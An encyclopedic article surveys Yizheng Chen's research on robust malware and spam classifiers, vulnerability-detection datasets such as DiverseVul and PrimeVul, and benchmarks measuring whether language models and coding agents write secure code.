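# Yizheng Chen on AI vulnerability detection and the security of AI-written code

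## Chen's background and early work on security classifiers

Yizheng Chen is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and computer security. In her recent research, she studies whether AI systems can find security flaws in software, avoid them when writing code, and repair them. She previously worked in an older area of the field, on classifiers, which are programs that learn from labeled examples to tell malicious files, apps and network traffic from harmless ones.

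Chen became interested in security in middle school, when she found malware on the family computer and worked out how to remove it, according to the University of Maryland's *Assistant Professor Yizheng Chen Joins UMIACS*. She earned her undergraduate degree in information security at Fudan University in Shanghai, according to the Maryland Cybersecurity Center, and her PhD at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2017. After postdoctoral posts at Columbia University and the University of California, Berkeley, she joined the University of Maryland as an assistant professor in fall 2023. She has since won a National Science Foundation CAREER award for research on secure code generation, according to the university's *Yizheng Chen Receives NSF CAREER Award to Advance Secure Code Generation Research*. She wrote nearly all of her papers with co-authors and is the first author of the five early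 ones described here.

### How to measure a detector

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalog of types of flaw, such as reading past the end of an array. Malware is a program or file that someone built to do harm, often through a vulnerability in other software. For example, a malicious PDF can take control of the program that opens it. Chen's early papers deal with malware, spam and botnets and her later ones with vulnerabilities, but the same few measures apply to both.

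Suppose a detector examines 10,000 apps, of which 1,000 are malware. It flags 990 apps, 900 of them malware and 90 harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless apps that the detector wrongly flags, here 90 of 9,000, or 1 percent. The false negative rate is the share of malware that it misses, here 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malware, here 900 of 990, or about 91 percent. Recall is the share of malware that the detector flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90 percent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.90 here. Because the harmonic mean is low when either number is low, a detector cannot get a high F1 score by flagging everything.

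### An attacker who adapts

Such scores are reliable only if the malware stays the same. That condition quickly fails for botnets, the networks of infected machines controlled by an attacker that Chen worked on at Georgia Tech. To find their controller, some infected machines generate long lists of domain names, most of which do not exist, and try them until one responds. Pleiades, a commercially deployed detector, uses the failed lookups. It links each machine to the nonexistent names it looked up, groups names requested by the same machines, and classifies each group by the character patterns in its names.

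In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (2017), Chen, Monrose and colleagues found two ways to defeat such clustering. Infected machines can look up one innocent-looking name for every malicious one, which fills the groups with noise. Or they can share fewer names with each other, so that the botnet no longer forms its own group and ends up in a large cluster of leftovers. The team considered attackers with three levels of knowledge, from one who sees only the machines already infected to one who holds the defender's entire dataset. How much the attacker knew hardly mattered for the noise attack. On traffic from a large telecommunications company, the rebuilt Pleiades mislabeled 1 of 267 clusters before the attack and all of them after it. The extra lookups did not expose the infected machines either. About 91 percent of them already ranked in the top 5 percent of the network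 for lookups of nonexistent names, so their rank barely moved.

Retraining the classifier on noisy clusters restored most of its accuracy against that kind of noise, but it also raised the false positive rate for one malware family, Pykspa, from 0.32 to 1.64 percent. A new kind of noise would require retraining again.

### Proving that an evasion cannot work

At Columbia, Chen looked for a defense that does not depend on having seen the attack. Her first subject was PDF malware, where classifiers reached 99 percent accuracy in tests but could still be fooled by trivial tricks. Padding a file to about seven million bytes could get it past Gmail's scanner. Other researchers tried the obvious remedy of training malware classifiers on evasive files as well, but the false positive rate rose to 67 percent in one case and as high as 85 percent in another.

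In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) defined a set of changes that an attacker may make to a malicious file, and trained a neural network so that they could prove, for most files, that no change in the set flips the verdict to benign. A PDF is structured as a tree, with branches for pages, metadata and so on. One of the robustness properties they defined allows the attacker to insert anything under any one branch below the root, such as any number of pages from a harmless document.

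Those variants are too numerous to test one by one. The branch for pages alone covers 1,195 yes-or-no features, which gives 2 to the power of 1,195 combinations, so the proof covers them all together. Each feature that the attacker can alter becomes a range from 0 to 1. Verification software then calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer through the network, making them too wide rather than too narrow, until it has a range that must contain every possible output. If every value in that range counts as malicious, no permitted insertion can evade the classifier. If some values count as benign, the result is inconclusive, because a real evasion may exist or the range may simply be too wide.

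To make such proofs succeed more often, the team trained the network on the sum of two errors:

L(y, f(x)) + max L(y, f(x̃))

Here x is a file, y is its true label, f is the network, L is the error, and the maximum is taken over every permitted variant x̃ of the file. The first term rewards accuracy on the original file, and the second rewards accuracy on the variant with the largest error.

For the main model, the proof succeeded on an average of 92.27 percent of the malicious test files across three properties. An ordinary network had no verified protection against insertion. The robust model still had an accuracy of 99.74 percent, but its false positive rate was 0.56 percent, eight times the ordinary network's 0.07 percent. The guarantee also covers only the permitted changes. In one experiment, attackers who could make other changes evaded the robust model with every file they tried,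 although they had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network.

Much then depends on which changes the set includes. Some changes are cheaper or easier for criminals than others. A spammer pays less for a new domain name than for a new server, and stripping a digital signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. Research on image recognition usually lets every feature move by the same small amount in both directions, which describes these attacks poorly.

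In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) built these differences into training. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and the lower the cost, the further the attacker may move that feature. The classifiers consist of decision trees, which sort items by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. For every candidate threshold, the training algorithm finds the examples that an attacker could push across it within these limits, places each on the side where it does the most damage, and scores the threshold on the result. In a test on spam links on Twitter, the best model raised the cost of evasion 10.6 times, measured against an attack that computes the lowest-cost successful evasion. This gain is a measurement, not a proof of robustness, and it came with a fall in accuracy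 from 99.38 to 96.54 percent and a rise in the false positive rate from 0.89 to 4.09 percent.

Another weakness of the PDF proofs is that each covers only one file, so every new file needs its own proof. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) therefore sought properties that hold for every possible input. For a classifier that detects Twitter spam accounts, one such property is that if two accounts differ only in their number of followers, the one with more followers must never receive a higher suspicion score. This property is again based on what evasion costs the attacker. The team analyzed 6,125 posts offering accounts for sale on an underground forum and found that prices rose with the number of followers, so a spammer would have to pay to look less suspicious this way.

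To enforce the rule, a solver searches all possible inputs for a pair of accounts that breaks it. If it finds one, the training software adds a constraint that rules the pair out, adjusts the classifier and runs the solver again. The process ends when the solver proves that no such pair exists, or fails if the constraints contradict each other. A classifier that satisfied five properties at once caught 81.6 percent of the spam accounts, 5.4 percentage points less than an unconstrained one, and its false positive rate was only 0.1 points higher. Training took a median of 29 hours on this dataset instead of about a minute. These drawbacks seem acceptable as long as the judgment about costs stays true. If followers became cheap, the classifier would still provably satisfy the properties, but they would offer very little protection.

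### Concept drift

A classifier becomes less accurate over time, even when no one deliberately tries to evade it, because the data it classifies changes. This change is called concept drift. Malware authors invent new types of attack, and developers update harmless apps. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on one year of Android apps and found that its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

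The standard solution is to have analysts label some new apps each month and then retrain the classifier. Analysts have time to label only a small fraction of the apps, so it matters a great deal which ones they label. A common approach is to pick the apps the classifier is least certain about, but a classifier can be confidently wrong about something it has never seen.

Chen and her co-authors first changed how the model represents apps. In contrastive learning, a neural network called an encoder turns each app into a point in space, and training moves similar apps together and dissimilar ones apart. Earlier work treated two malware families as no more alike than malware and a harmless app. As a result, a new family often landed among the harmless apps, which are by far the most numerous. The 2023 method uses degrees of similarity instead. Apps from the same malware family should be as close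 together as possible. Malicious apps from different families should be within a distance m of each other, as should any two harmless apps, and malicious apps should be at least 2m from harmless ones. A new family then tends to fall near other malware or in the gap between the two groups.

To address that gap, the method selects which apps analysts should label. For each new app, it treats the classifier's guess as the true label, finds the nearest apps in the training data, and calculates how badly the guess fits their labels and distances. It combines this measure with the classifier's ordinary uncertainty into a score called the pseudo loss. An app classified as malware and surrounded by malware scores low and needs no human attention, even if it has drifted a little. An app with both malicious and harmless neighbors scores high and goes to an analyst. Training on the new labels improves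 the map of distances, which improves the next month's selection.

The team tested this on apps from 2012 to 2018, training on past data and testing on the following month. Without updates, the classifier missed 38 percent of malware on average. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14 percent and the new one missed 9 percent, while false positives fell from 0.86 to 0.48 percent. Each half of the method helped on its own, and combining them worked best.

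In June 2014, for example, both the new method and the strongest competing method missed every sample of Mecor, a ransomware family. The new method selected Mecor samples for labeling, and its F1 score recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month. The competing method selected none, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year.

The results were weaker on apps from 2019 to 2021, where the method missed about 28 percent of malware with 200 labels a month, compared with 40 percent for the best earlier method. The team also simulated the analysts by using labels from later antivirus results, which a person working in that month would not have had. An attacker could gradually shift the classifier by submitting apps designed to be selected for labeling, a risk that Chen and colleagues left as an open problem.

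### False alarms and realistic tests

These papers share two concerns with Chen's later work on vulnerabilities. One is false alarms. If the detector from the earlier example, with its 1 percent false positive rate, scans 10,000 apps of which only 10 are malware, it finds 9 of them and raises about 100 false alarms. Its precision drops from 91 percent to about 8 percent, although the detector has not changed. Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, and Chen and colleagues gave it as the reason that a low false positive rate is crucial for a security classifier. The rise in the false positive rate to 4.09 percent in the Twitter experiment therefore looks much more serious than the small loss of accuracy suggests.

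The other concern is that tests may not resemble deployment, and Chen's own early experiments were open to this criticism. The PDF test set held more malicious files than harmless ones. For the Twitter data, the teams split the examples between training and testing at random, so the tests did not measure how well a classifier handles later data. The Android study was stricter. Nine in ten of its apps were harmless, and the team ordered them by date and chose the model's settings by how well they worked on later months. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) later used that study's method to examine leakage, the overlap between training and test data that can make a detector look better than it is. Chen faced the same problem again in source code, where she and her co-authors built DiverseVul, a dataset of vulnerable functions.

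## Measuring whether AI can detect vulnerable code

A model needs labeled examples to learn to recognize vulnerable code. Programmers do not label security flaws as they write them, so researchers usually take the examples from repairs. Software projects record each change to their source code as a "commit". A commit that repairs a security flaw is called a vulnerability-fixing commit, and it preserves the code from before and after the repair.

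### Building DiverseVul from repairs

In *DIVERSEVUL*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) started with 29 websites that track security issues and kept the two with the most links to commits, Snyk and Red Hat's Bugzilla. They downloaded each report's title, text and commit links. Developers discussing a flaw may also link to the commit that caused it, so the team dropped links from comments containing "introduced" or "first included". They also manually checked every commit that changed ten or more functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program.

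They then extracted the functions from the C and C++ files that each commit had changed. They labeled the old version of every changed function "vulnerable", and the new version "nonvulnerable", along with every unchanged function in those files. After removing duplicates, they had 18,945 vulnerable functions and 330,492 nonvulnerable ones, from 7,514 commits in 797 projects. The vulnerabilities covered 150 CWEs.

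To see what models could learn from such data, they merged DiverseVul with five earlier datasets and tested 11 model architectures. One was a graph neural network, which represents a function as a graph of how data and control flow through it. The other ten were language models with 60 to 220 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. When trained on all the merged data, the best language model, NatGen, had an F1 score of 0.472, against 0.298 for the graph network. Earlier training mattered more than model size. CodeT5 Small, the smallest language model, had already been trained to predict the names of variables and functions in code, and it beat seven larger ones.

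NatGen found 43.3 percent of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of the others. At those rates, in a program with 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, it would find about 9 of the 20 and also flag about 349 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so only about 2.4 percent of its alarms would be right. In the team's own test, about 52 percent were right, because roughly 8 percent of the functions in the merged data were labeled vulnerable. Chen and her co-authors judged the false positive rate far too high for practical use.

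Even these results came from models that had already seen other code from the same projects. When the team kept 95 projects out of training, CodeT5 Small's F1 score fell from 0.49 on familiar projects to 0.094 on the new ones. Penalizing errors on vulnerable functions more heavily during training raised the score on new projects only to 0.172. The team was unsure of the cause but suspected that the models had learned the coding habits of particular projects.

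The team also examined 50 functions labeled vulnerable in DiverseVul and found that only 60 percent of the labels were right. In 10 percent of cases the flaw was spread across several functions, in 12 percent the programmer had changed a harmless function to fit a repair elsewhere, and in 18 percent the change had nothing to do with the flaw. Wrong labels, known as label noise, train a model on false examples and then distort its test score. DiverseVul's labels were still more accurate than those in a sample from three earlier datasets, where only 36 percent were right.

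### PrimeVul's stricter test

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), Ding, Fu and colleagues, with Chen as last-named author, tried to correct these faults by introducing a dataset called PrimeVul. It draws on the commits in DiverseVul and three older datasets, but labels a function as vulnerable only if the commit changed no other function or the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database points to that function. The entry must name either the function itself or a file in which the commit changed only that function.

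In samples of 50 functions, 86 percent of labels were correct under the single-function rule and 92 percent under the database rule. But these rules left PrimeVul with 6,968 vulnerable functions, far fewer than DiverseVul alone has. PrimeVul also contains 228,800 other functions.

The team also looked for leakage between training and test data. In CVEFixes, an older dataset, 18.9 percent of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training set. The figure was 12.7 percent in BigVul, which is widely used, and 3.3 percent even in DiverseVul, because its duplicate check treated copies with different spacing as different functions. PrimeVul's check ignores spacing, and the dataset has no such copies.

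With a random split, a model may also train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version. PrimeVul therefore splits the data by time, using the oldest 80 percent for training, the next 10 percent for tuning, and the newest 10 percent for testing. It keeps functions from the same commit in the same set.

Ding and colleagues also changed the scoring. Their Vulnerability Detection Score is the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5 percent of harmless ones, so a lower score is better. In the program with 10,000 functions, that limit allows about 50 false alarms instead of 349.

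A separate test pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, and the two share at least 80 percent of their text. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. It can fail by flagging both, clearing both, or flagging only the repaired version. A detector that merely recognizes risky-looking code will usually give both versions the same answer.

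Results on the new dataset were far worse. StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 0.683 when trained and tested on BigVul, but only 0.031 when trained on BigVul and tested on PrimeVul. This widely quoted drop exaggerates the difference between the two tests, because the model had trained on BigVul's poor labels. After training on PrimeVul, it scored 0.181. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul's test set, at about 2.7 percent against 4.5 percent in BigVul, which by itself lowers precision and therefore F1. But the Vulnerability Detection Score, which does not depend on how common vulnerable functions are, also worsened. By that measure, StarCoder2 missed 69 percent of the flaws when trained and tested on BigVul, and 90 percent when trained and tested on PrimeVul.

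GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 12.9 percent of the pairs right when asked to reason step by step. Random guessing got 22.7 percent, and Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not even outperform it. That comparison is too harsh, for a reason that Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, later worked out. Suppose a detector ignores the code and flags each function with probability p. The expected shares of pairs are then:

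right = reversed = p(1 − p)

A coin toss, with p = 0.5, therefore gets 25 percent of pairs right but also reverses 25 percent. A better measure is the share right minus the share reversed, which is zero for any detector that guesses blindly. GPT-4 reversed 8.3 percent of the pairs, so it scores about 5 points on this measure. It could sometimes tell the two versions apart, but far too rarely to be useful.

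### What a single function can show

In both datasets, a model must judge one function without seeing the code around it. Ding and colleagues acknowledged that this "may be asking an impossible question", since a function's safety often depends on whether other parts of the program have already checked the input.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, studied how often this happens. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions labeled vulnerable, 100 each from the BigVul, DiverseVul and Devign datasets. They judged 65 of the 100 DiverseVul labels to be correct, close to the 60 percent that Chen's team had found. Of the 300 functions, 151 were vulnerable, and confirming each one required outside context.

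One function in DiverseVul, for example, divides by a number it receives from other code without checking whether that number is zero. A zero would crash the program, but every piece of code that calls the function might already check for it. The reverse problem was just as common. For 82 of 90 functions labeled secure, the researchers could invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

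This seems to contradict the DiverseVul study, in which Chen and colleagues rejected a label if the flaw could not be recognized from the function alone, and still accepted 60 percent of the labels. The two teams probably meant different things by recognizing a flaw. Chen's team knew about the repair and asked whether the function contained the flaw, while Risse and colleagues asked whether the function's code alone was enough to determine if it was vulnerable. A careful reviewer would question an unchecked division without knowing whether the divisor could ever be zero. A function-level detector can also flag such code as suspicious, but a yes-or-no test counts the flag as a final judgment that the code is vulnerable.

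Risse and colleagues also showed that a model can score well without understanding code. On BigVul, a simple classifier given only word counts had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published model. On DiverseVul, the scores were 0.11 and 0.48, so it appears harder to score well on that dataset from word counts alone.

They did not examine PrimeVul, but it shares the problem of missing context. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) points out that a fix to a single function can still depend on how the rest of the program behaves. *VULPO* (2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel, in which a function gets text from a helper and uses it without checking it. The helper calls a second helper, which returns nothing when memory runs out, and the program can then crash. A small language model consistently labeled the first function safe when given only that function, but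 recognized the flaw when also given both helpers.

PrimeVul's "benign" labels are uncertain too. In *Security Is Relative*, Wang and Huang (2026) found two nearly identical copies of a function from the programming language mruby, one labeled benign and the other vulnerable. The first was labeled benign because a commit had just repaired one flaw in it, and the second was labeled vulnerable because it still contained another flaw. They found ten such conflicts between similar functions in the paired test set. That is a small number, but Ding and colleagues had checked only the vulnerable labels.

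### Results from 2025 and 2026

*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 227 studies and found them hard to compare because many used their own datasets, metrics and splits. PrimeVul has since become the usual shared test, and *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) calls it the de facto benchmark.

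Much stronger models have made little difference to the pair scores. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave recent models 200 PrimeVul pairs, one function at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9 percent of the pairs right, GPT-5.2 8 percent and Grok 4.3 18 percent. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 17 percent. With only 200 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 5 points.

The same experiments support the case against F1. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 had a correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions in a pair, but only 0.16 with the share of pairs it got right. When half the functions are vulnerable, a detector that flags everything has an F1 score of 0.67.

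Code may contain useful information even when a model's pair scores are low. Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity instead of its written answer. On pairs of nearly equal length, a typical probe rated the vulnerable version as riskier 78 percent of the time. In the six models for which they compared probes with written answers, the written answers did little better than chance. However, the probes mostly relied on code that repairs add, and they were close to chance when a repair removed code. They may have learned to recognize repairs more than flaws. Choosing the riskier of two versions is also easier than judging one version alone.

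Other researchers have built systems around the models to supply the missing context. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks suspicious lines and then traces their variables through the rest of the project. A language model generates arguments for and against a vulnerability using only that evidence, and a second check can overturn its verdict. The system got 122 of 435 pairs right, or 28 percent.

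*VulTriage* (2026) adds descriptions of known types of flaw and facts about the program's structure to the prompt. Its published result with GPT-4o, 33.8 percent, is the highest for a system that is not given the repair in advance. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) could not replicate that result, and measured 26 percent when they ran VulTriage on a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Their system, REVA, combines a probe with information about the surrounding project and takes about one second per function.

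The table compares these results on the same 435 pairs. The false positive rate is the share of repaired functions that the system flagged.

| System and model | Pairs right | Pairs reversed | False positive rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulTriage, GPT-4o (published) | 33.8% | 6.7% | 54.3% | Lbath and Amini |
| AEGIS, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.0% | 14.5% | 36.8% | Fang and colleagues |
| VulTriage, GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.0% | 7.6% | 46.0% | Lbath and Amini |
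| REVA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 22.3% | 2.3% | 40.0% | Lbath and Amini |

AEGIS got the most pairs right, excluding the published VulTriage result. After subtracting reversed pairs, though, REVA leads with 20 points, ahead of VulTriage with about 18 and AEGIS with about 14. The false positive rates are much higher than NatGen's 3.5 percent, but these systems were judging repaired functions that closely resemble vulnerable ones. They would probably flag less of a program's ordinary code. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Lbath and Amini report the Vulnerability Detection Score, so it is unclear how many flaws their systems would find within the 0.5 percent limit.

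Wang and Huang report a much higher figure, 64.4 percent, but their system solves an easier problem. Before judging a function, it reads the vulnerable and repaired versions, the public description of the flaw, and the programmer's note on the repair. From these it writes a rule that the repaired version satisfies and the vulnerable one breaks. The result suggests that a model can often check code against a known security rule, but someone looking for an unknown flaw has no such rule.

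The steep fall in performance found earlier on unfamiliar projects may have been particular to the older models and tests. When Lbath and Amini kept the projects in training and evaluation separate, REVA's accuracy dropped by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, though it started at a modest 66 percent or so. It lost about 6 points on PrimeVul's test set, which they attribute to the newer code there. This result supports splitting the data by date.

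The case for more context is less simple than the critics' examples suggest. Removing the project information from REVA made no significant difference on PrimeVul, which Lbath and Amini attribute to the dataset's short functions. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* found that simply adding surrounding code to the prompt did not solve the problem. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) instead proposes a system that reports the conditions under which a function would be vulnerable. The evaluation still uses PrimeVul's method of comparing each function with its repaired version.

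The PrimeVul paper's broadest conclusion, that language models were a long way from usefully detecting vulnerabilities, is out of date. It still holds for models that read a single function and answer yes or no, but LLM agents, which can explore a whole program and run tests on it, now find vulnerabilities in real software.

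## Measuring whether AI writes secure code

Language models can find flaws in software, but they can also add flaws to the software they write. Chen begins her lectures on the subject with a short example in C. A programmer uses GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to write the body of a function that should return the character at a given position in an array, or −1 if the position is outside the array. Copilot's code returns −1 if "index > size" and otherwise reads the array at that index.

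The check is off by one. Array positions in C start at 0, so an array of three characters has positions 0, 1 and 2. If a user enters 3, the condition "3 > 3" is false, and the program reads whatever lies next in memory, because C does not check bounds. The condition should have been "index >= size". The code compiles and gives the right answer for 0, 1, 2 and 4, so a programmer who tries it a few times could easily miss the flaw.

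Chen used this example in *Benchmarking Security of Code LLMs* (2024) to introduce the problem of measuring security in code LLMs, large language models that write, complete or analyze code. She used it again in a course lecture, *Insecurity of AI Coding Assistants* (2026). Both lectures cite an early study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, in which 40 percent of the programs Copilot wrote for 89 prompts were vulnerable. That version of Copilot is long out of date, and Chen also objects to how researchers scored such tests.

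### Secure code that does not work

The usual score was the security rate, the percentage of secure programs among the distinct generated programs that compile. Chen objects that this rate ignores duplicates and programs that do not compile, when every generated program should count. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, its security rate is 50 percent, but a programmer who asks once has only a 10 percent chance of getting the secure one. Her more serious objection is that the rate ignores whether the code works, so a function that does nothing usually counts as secure.

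With Yanjun Fu, Ethan Baker and Yu Ding, Chen proposed two new measures in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024). Both build on pass@k, the expected chance that at least one of k generated programs works correctly. To estimate it, researchers generate n programs for each task and count the number, c, that pass the unit tests, which check a piece of code against known right answers. They then average this quantity over all tasks:

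pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. For secure-pass@k, the expected chance that at least one of k programs is both correct and secure, they count only the s programs that pass the security tests as well:

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

The other new measure, secure@k_pass, considers only the programs that work, and gives the chance that at least one of k of them is secure:

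secure@k_pass = 1 − C(c − s, k) / C(c, k)

Suppose a model writes ten distinct programs for one task, and all ten compile. Six work, and three of those six are secure. The four that fail have no security flaws. The security rate is 70 percent, because seven of the ten programs are secure. The pass@1 score is 60 percent, but secure-pass@1 is 30 percent, because only three programs both work and are secure. Half of the working programs are secure, so secure@1_pass is 50 percent. The chance that at least one of two attempts both works and is secure, secure-pass@2, is 1 − 21/45, or about 53 percent, though the programmer would still have to recognize which program was secure.

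Prefix tuning, a leading defense that Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev introduced in 2023, looked less effective under the new measures. It leaves the model unchanged but trains a short sequence of numbers, placed ahead of the prompt, that steers the model toward secure code. In the original tests, it raised the security rate from 59 to 92 percent. Fu and her co-authors tested it on CodeGuard+, their own set of 91 prompts covering 34 CWEs. The security rate rose by 18.26 points, according to Chen's slides, but a measure that also requires the code to work rose by only 2.07 points. Prefix tuning had made the code more secure partly by sacrificing correctness.

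### Constrained decoding

Fu and her co-authors also proposed a defense called constrained decoding, which requires no training. A language model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. A procedure called decoding then chooses one. Constrained decoding adds rules that the finished program must satisfy. For the array function, a rule could require the text of a correct bounds check. Another could ban a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits.

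One version of the method develops several partial programs in parallel. It drops any that contain a banned phrase and makes sure that some of the rest move toward including the required phrases. Another version starts from a complete draft and repeatedly adjusts all of it to find a program that satisfies the rules and to which the model assigns a high probability. The team found constrained decoding more effective than prefix tuning.

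The drawback is that whoever writes the rules has to know which flaw to expect. A required phrase can also appear in the wrong place. The method is hard to use on large projects too. When Chen and other colleagues later built a benchmark from real software, they lacked the computing power to test constrained decoding or prefix tuning on it.

### Code inside real projects

That benchmark was a response to the small scale of earlier tests, in which a model usually wrote a short, self-contained program. Programmers more often change a small part of a large project, where "security bugs are deeply contextual," as Chihao Shen says in the University of Maryland's *Synthesizing Code and Chords* (2026). Shen, a doctoral student Chen advises, is the first author of the benchmark's later version.

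Dilgren, Chiniya and colleagues (2025) built *SecRepoBench*, a set of 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. They started with flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found by fuzzing, or feeding a program many generated inputs to make it fail. They kept only repairs that changed a single function, a rule PrimeVul had used to get accurate labels. They cut out the repaired lines, often with some of the surrounding code, and wrote a description of what the missing code should do. The description does not mention security, so a model could fill the gap with either safe or unsafe code.

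To check correctness, the team used unit tests written by the projects' developers. They inserted a print statement into each function and ran the whole test suite to see which tests reached it. To check security, they ran the input that had originally crashed the program. They kept a task only if the old code still crashed on that input and the repaired code did not.

The first 19 models tested on SecRepoBench did badly. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, had a secure-pass@1 of 28.0 percent, compared with 58.6 percent on SecCodePLT, an earlier benchmark of short Python functions. Chen's 2026 slides list OpenAI's o3 at 35.9 percent on SecRepoBench, 62.5 percent on SecCodePLT and 46.9 percent on BaxBench, a set of small web applications. SecRepoBench's public leaderboard lists o3 slightly lower, at 32.4 percent.

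The programming languages also differ, so these gaps do not measure the effect of project size alone. More than half of the SecRepoBench tasks involve overflows of a program's working memory, a kind of flaw that Python largely prevents. But some of the failures clearly occurred because the models did not know the surrounding code. Each model saw the unfinished function and five others that a search program had picked from the project. Most of Claude's incorrect answers did not compile, and the most common compilation error was a reference to a nonexistent part of a data structure, apparently because Claude had guessed the name.

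Dilgren and colleagues also examined 41 of Claude's answers that worked but were insecure. In 12 of them a check was missing, and in 7 a check was present but wrong, as in Chen's array example. In the spell-checker Hunspell, the developers' fix checks that an index is smaller than the length of a word before using it, and Claude left that check out. Conversely, across seven models, between 34 and 57 percent of the answers that passed the security test failed the unit tests, which supports Chen's objection to scoring security alone.

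Reminding models to write secure code made little difference on SecRepoBench. The most detailed reminder, which explained how to avoid the specific flaw in each task, raised secure-pass@1 by 19.0 points on SecCodePLT but by only 1.6 points on SecRepoBench, averaged over ten models. A general instruction to write secure code added 4.9 points on SecCodePLT and 0.4 on SecRepoBench. The ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may benefit more from such reminders.

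### Coding agents and newer models

An agent can open the files it needs, compile its code and correct mistakes, so it avoids some of the disadvantages the first models had. The University of Maryland's *SecRepoBench* leaderboard lists models both alone and inside agent software such as OpenHands and Claude Code. The last column here divides secure-pass@1 by pass@1 to give the share of working code that was also secure.

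| Setup | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 47.5% | 32.4% | 68% |
| o3 with OpenHands | 76.4% | 53.5% | 70% |
| GPT-5 alone | 54.1% | 39.3% | 73% |
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 79.6% | 51.3% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 52.2% | 31.1% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code | 74.5% | 50.3% | 68% |

Agents raised the main score by 12 to 21 points, and o3 with OpenHands had the best result overall. Most of the gain came from writing more working code. The share of working code that passed the security test rose for Claude, barely changed for o3 and fell for GPT-5. About a third of the agents' working code still failed that test.

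These models are from 2025. Other groups have tested agents on larger jobs than filling a gap in one function. SusVibes (Zhao et al., 2025) contains 186 tasks from real projects. The best agent tested wrote working code for 57 percent of the tasks, but only 11.8 percent of the tasks got code that was also secure. Hints about the type of flaw to avoid raised the secure share by about 3 points and lowered correctness by as much as 7. *SecureVibeBench*, by Junkai Chen, Huang and colleagues, recreates 105 situations in which human developers introduced a flaw. The best agent wrote correct and secure code for 23.8 percent of them.

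Newer models have improved, though more in correctness than in security. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, runs its own leaderboard with tasks from SusVibes. In September 2026, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had taken first place, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable's code worked in 87.2 percent of tasks and passed the security tests in 37.4 percent, so more than half of its working code was still insecure. Its security score is about three times the best in the original study, but the comparison is inexact because the tests have changed since then.

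### Requests that change along the way

In all of these tests, the model or agent receives the whole request at once. But programmers often ask for something simple, look at the result and then ask for more. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, including Chen as last-named author, tested whether working this way affects security. They had GPT-4o turn each of 792 tasks from SecCodePLT and BaxBench into three conversations of three requests each. Reviewers then checked all 2,376 conversations and rewrote the faulty ones.

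One original task is to write a function that runs any system command a user enters, with any arguments. In the "expansion" version, the programmer first asks for commands without arguments, then with one argument, then with any number. In the "editing" version, the programmer first asks for one fixed command, then changes their mind. In the "refactoring" version, the programmer asks the model to reorganize its code into smaller functions. All three end with the same goal as the original, so the original unit and security tests still apply.

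Claude Opus 4 wrote correct and secure code for 51.9 percent of the single requests. Its score fell to 47.7 percent in refactoring conversations, 41.7 percent in editing and 30.8 percent in expansion, an average drop of about 12 points. The paper's summary reports a consistent drop of 20 to 27 percent, but that range fits only the worst cases, mostly agents on expansion tasks. The scoring may also have contributed to the large drop for expansion, because the team joined the code from all three turns before testing it in those tasks.

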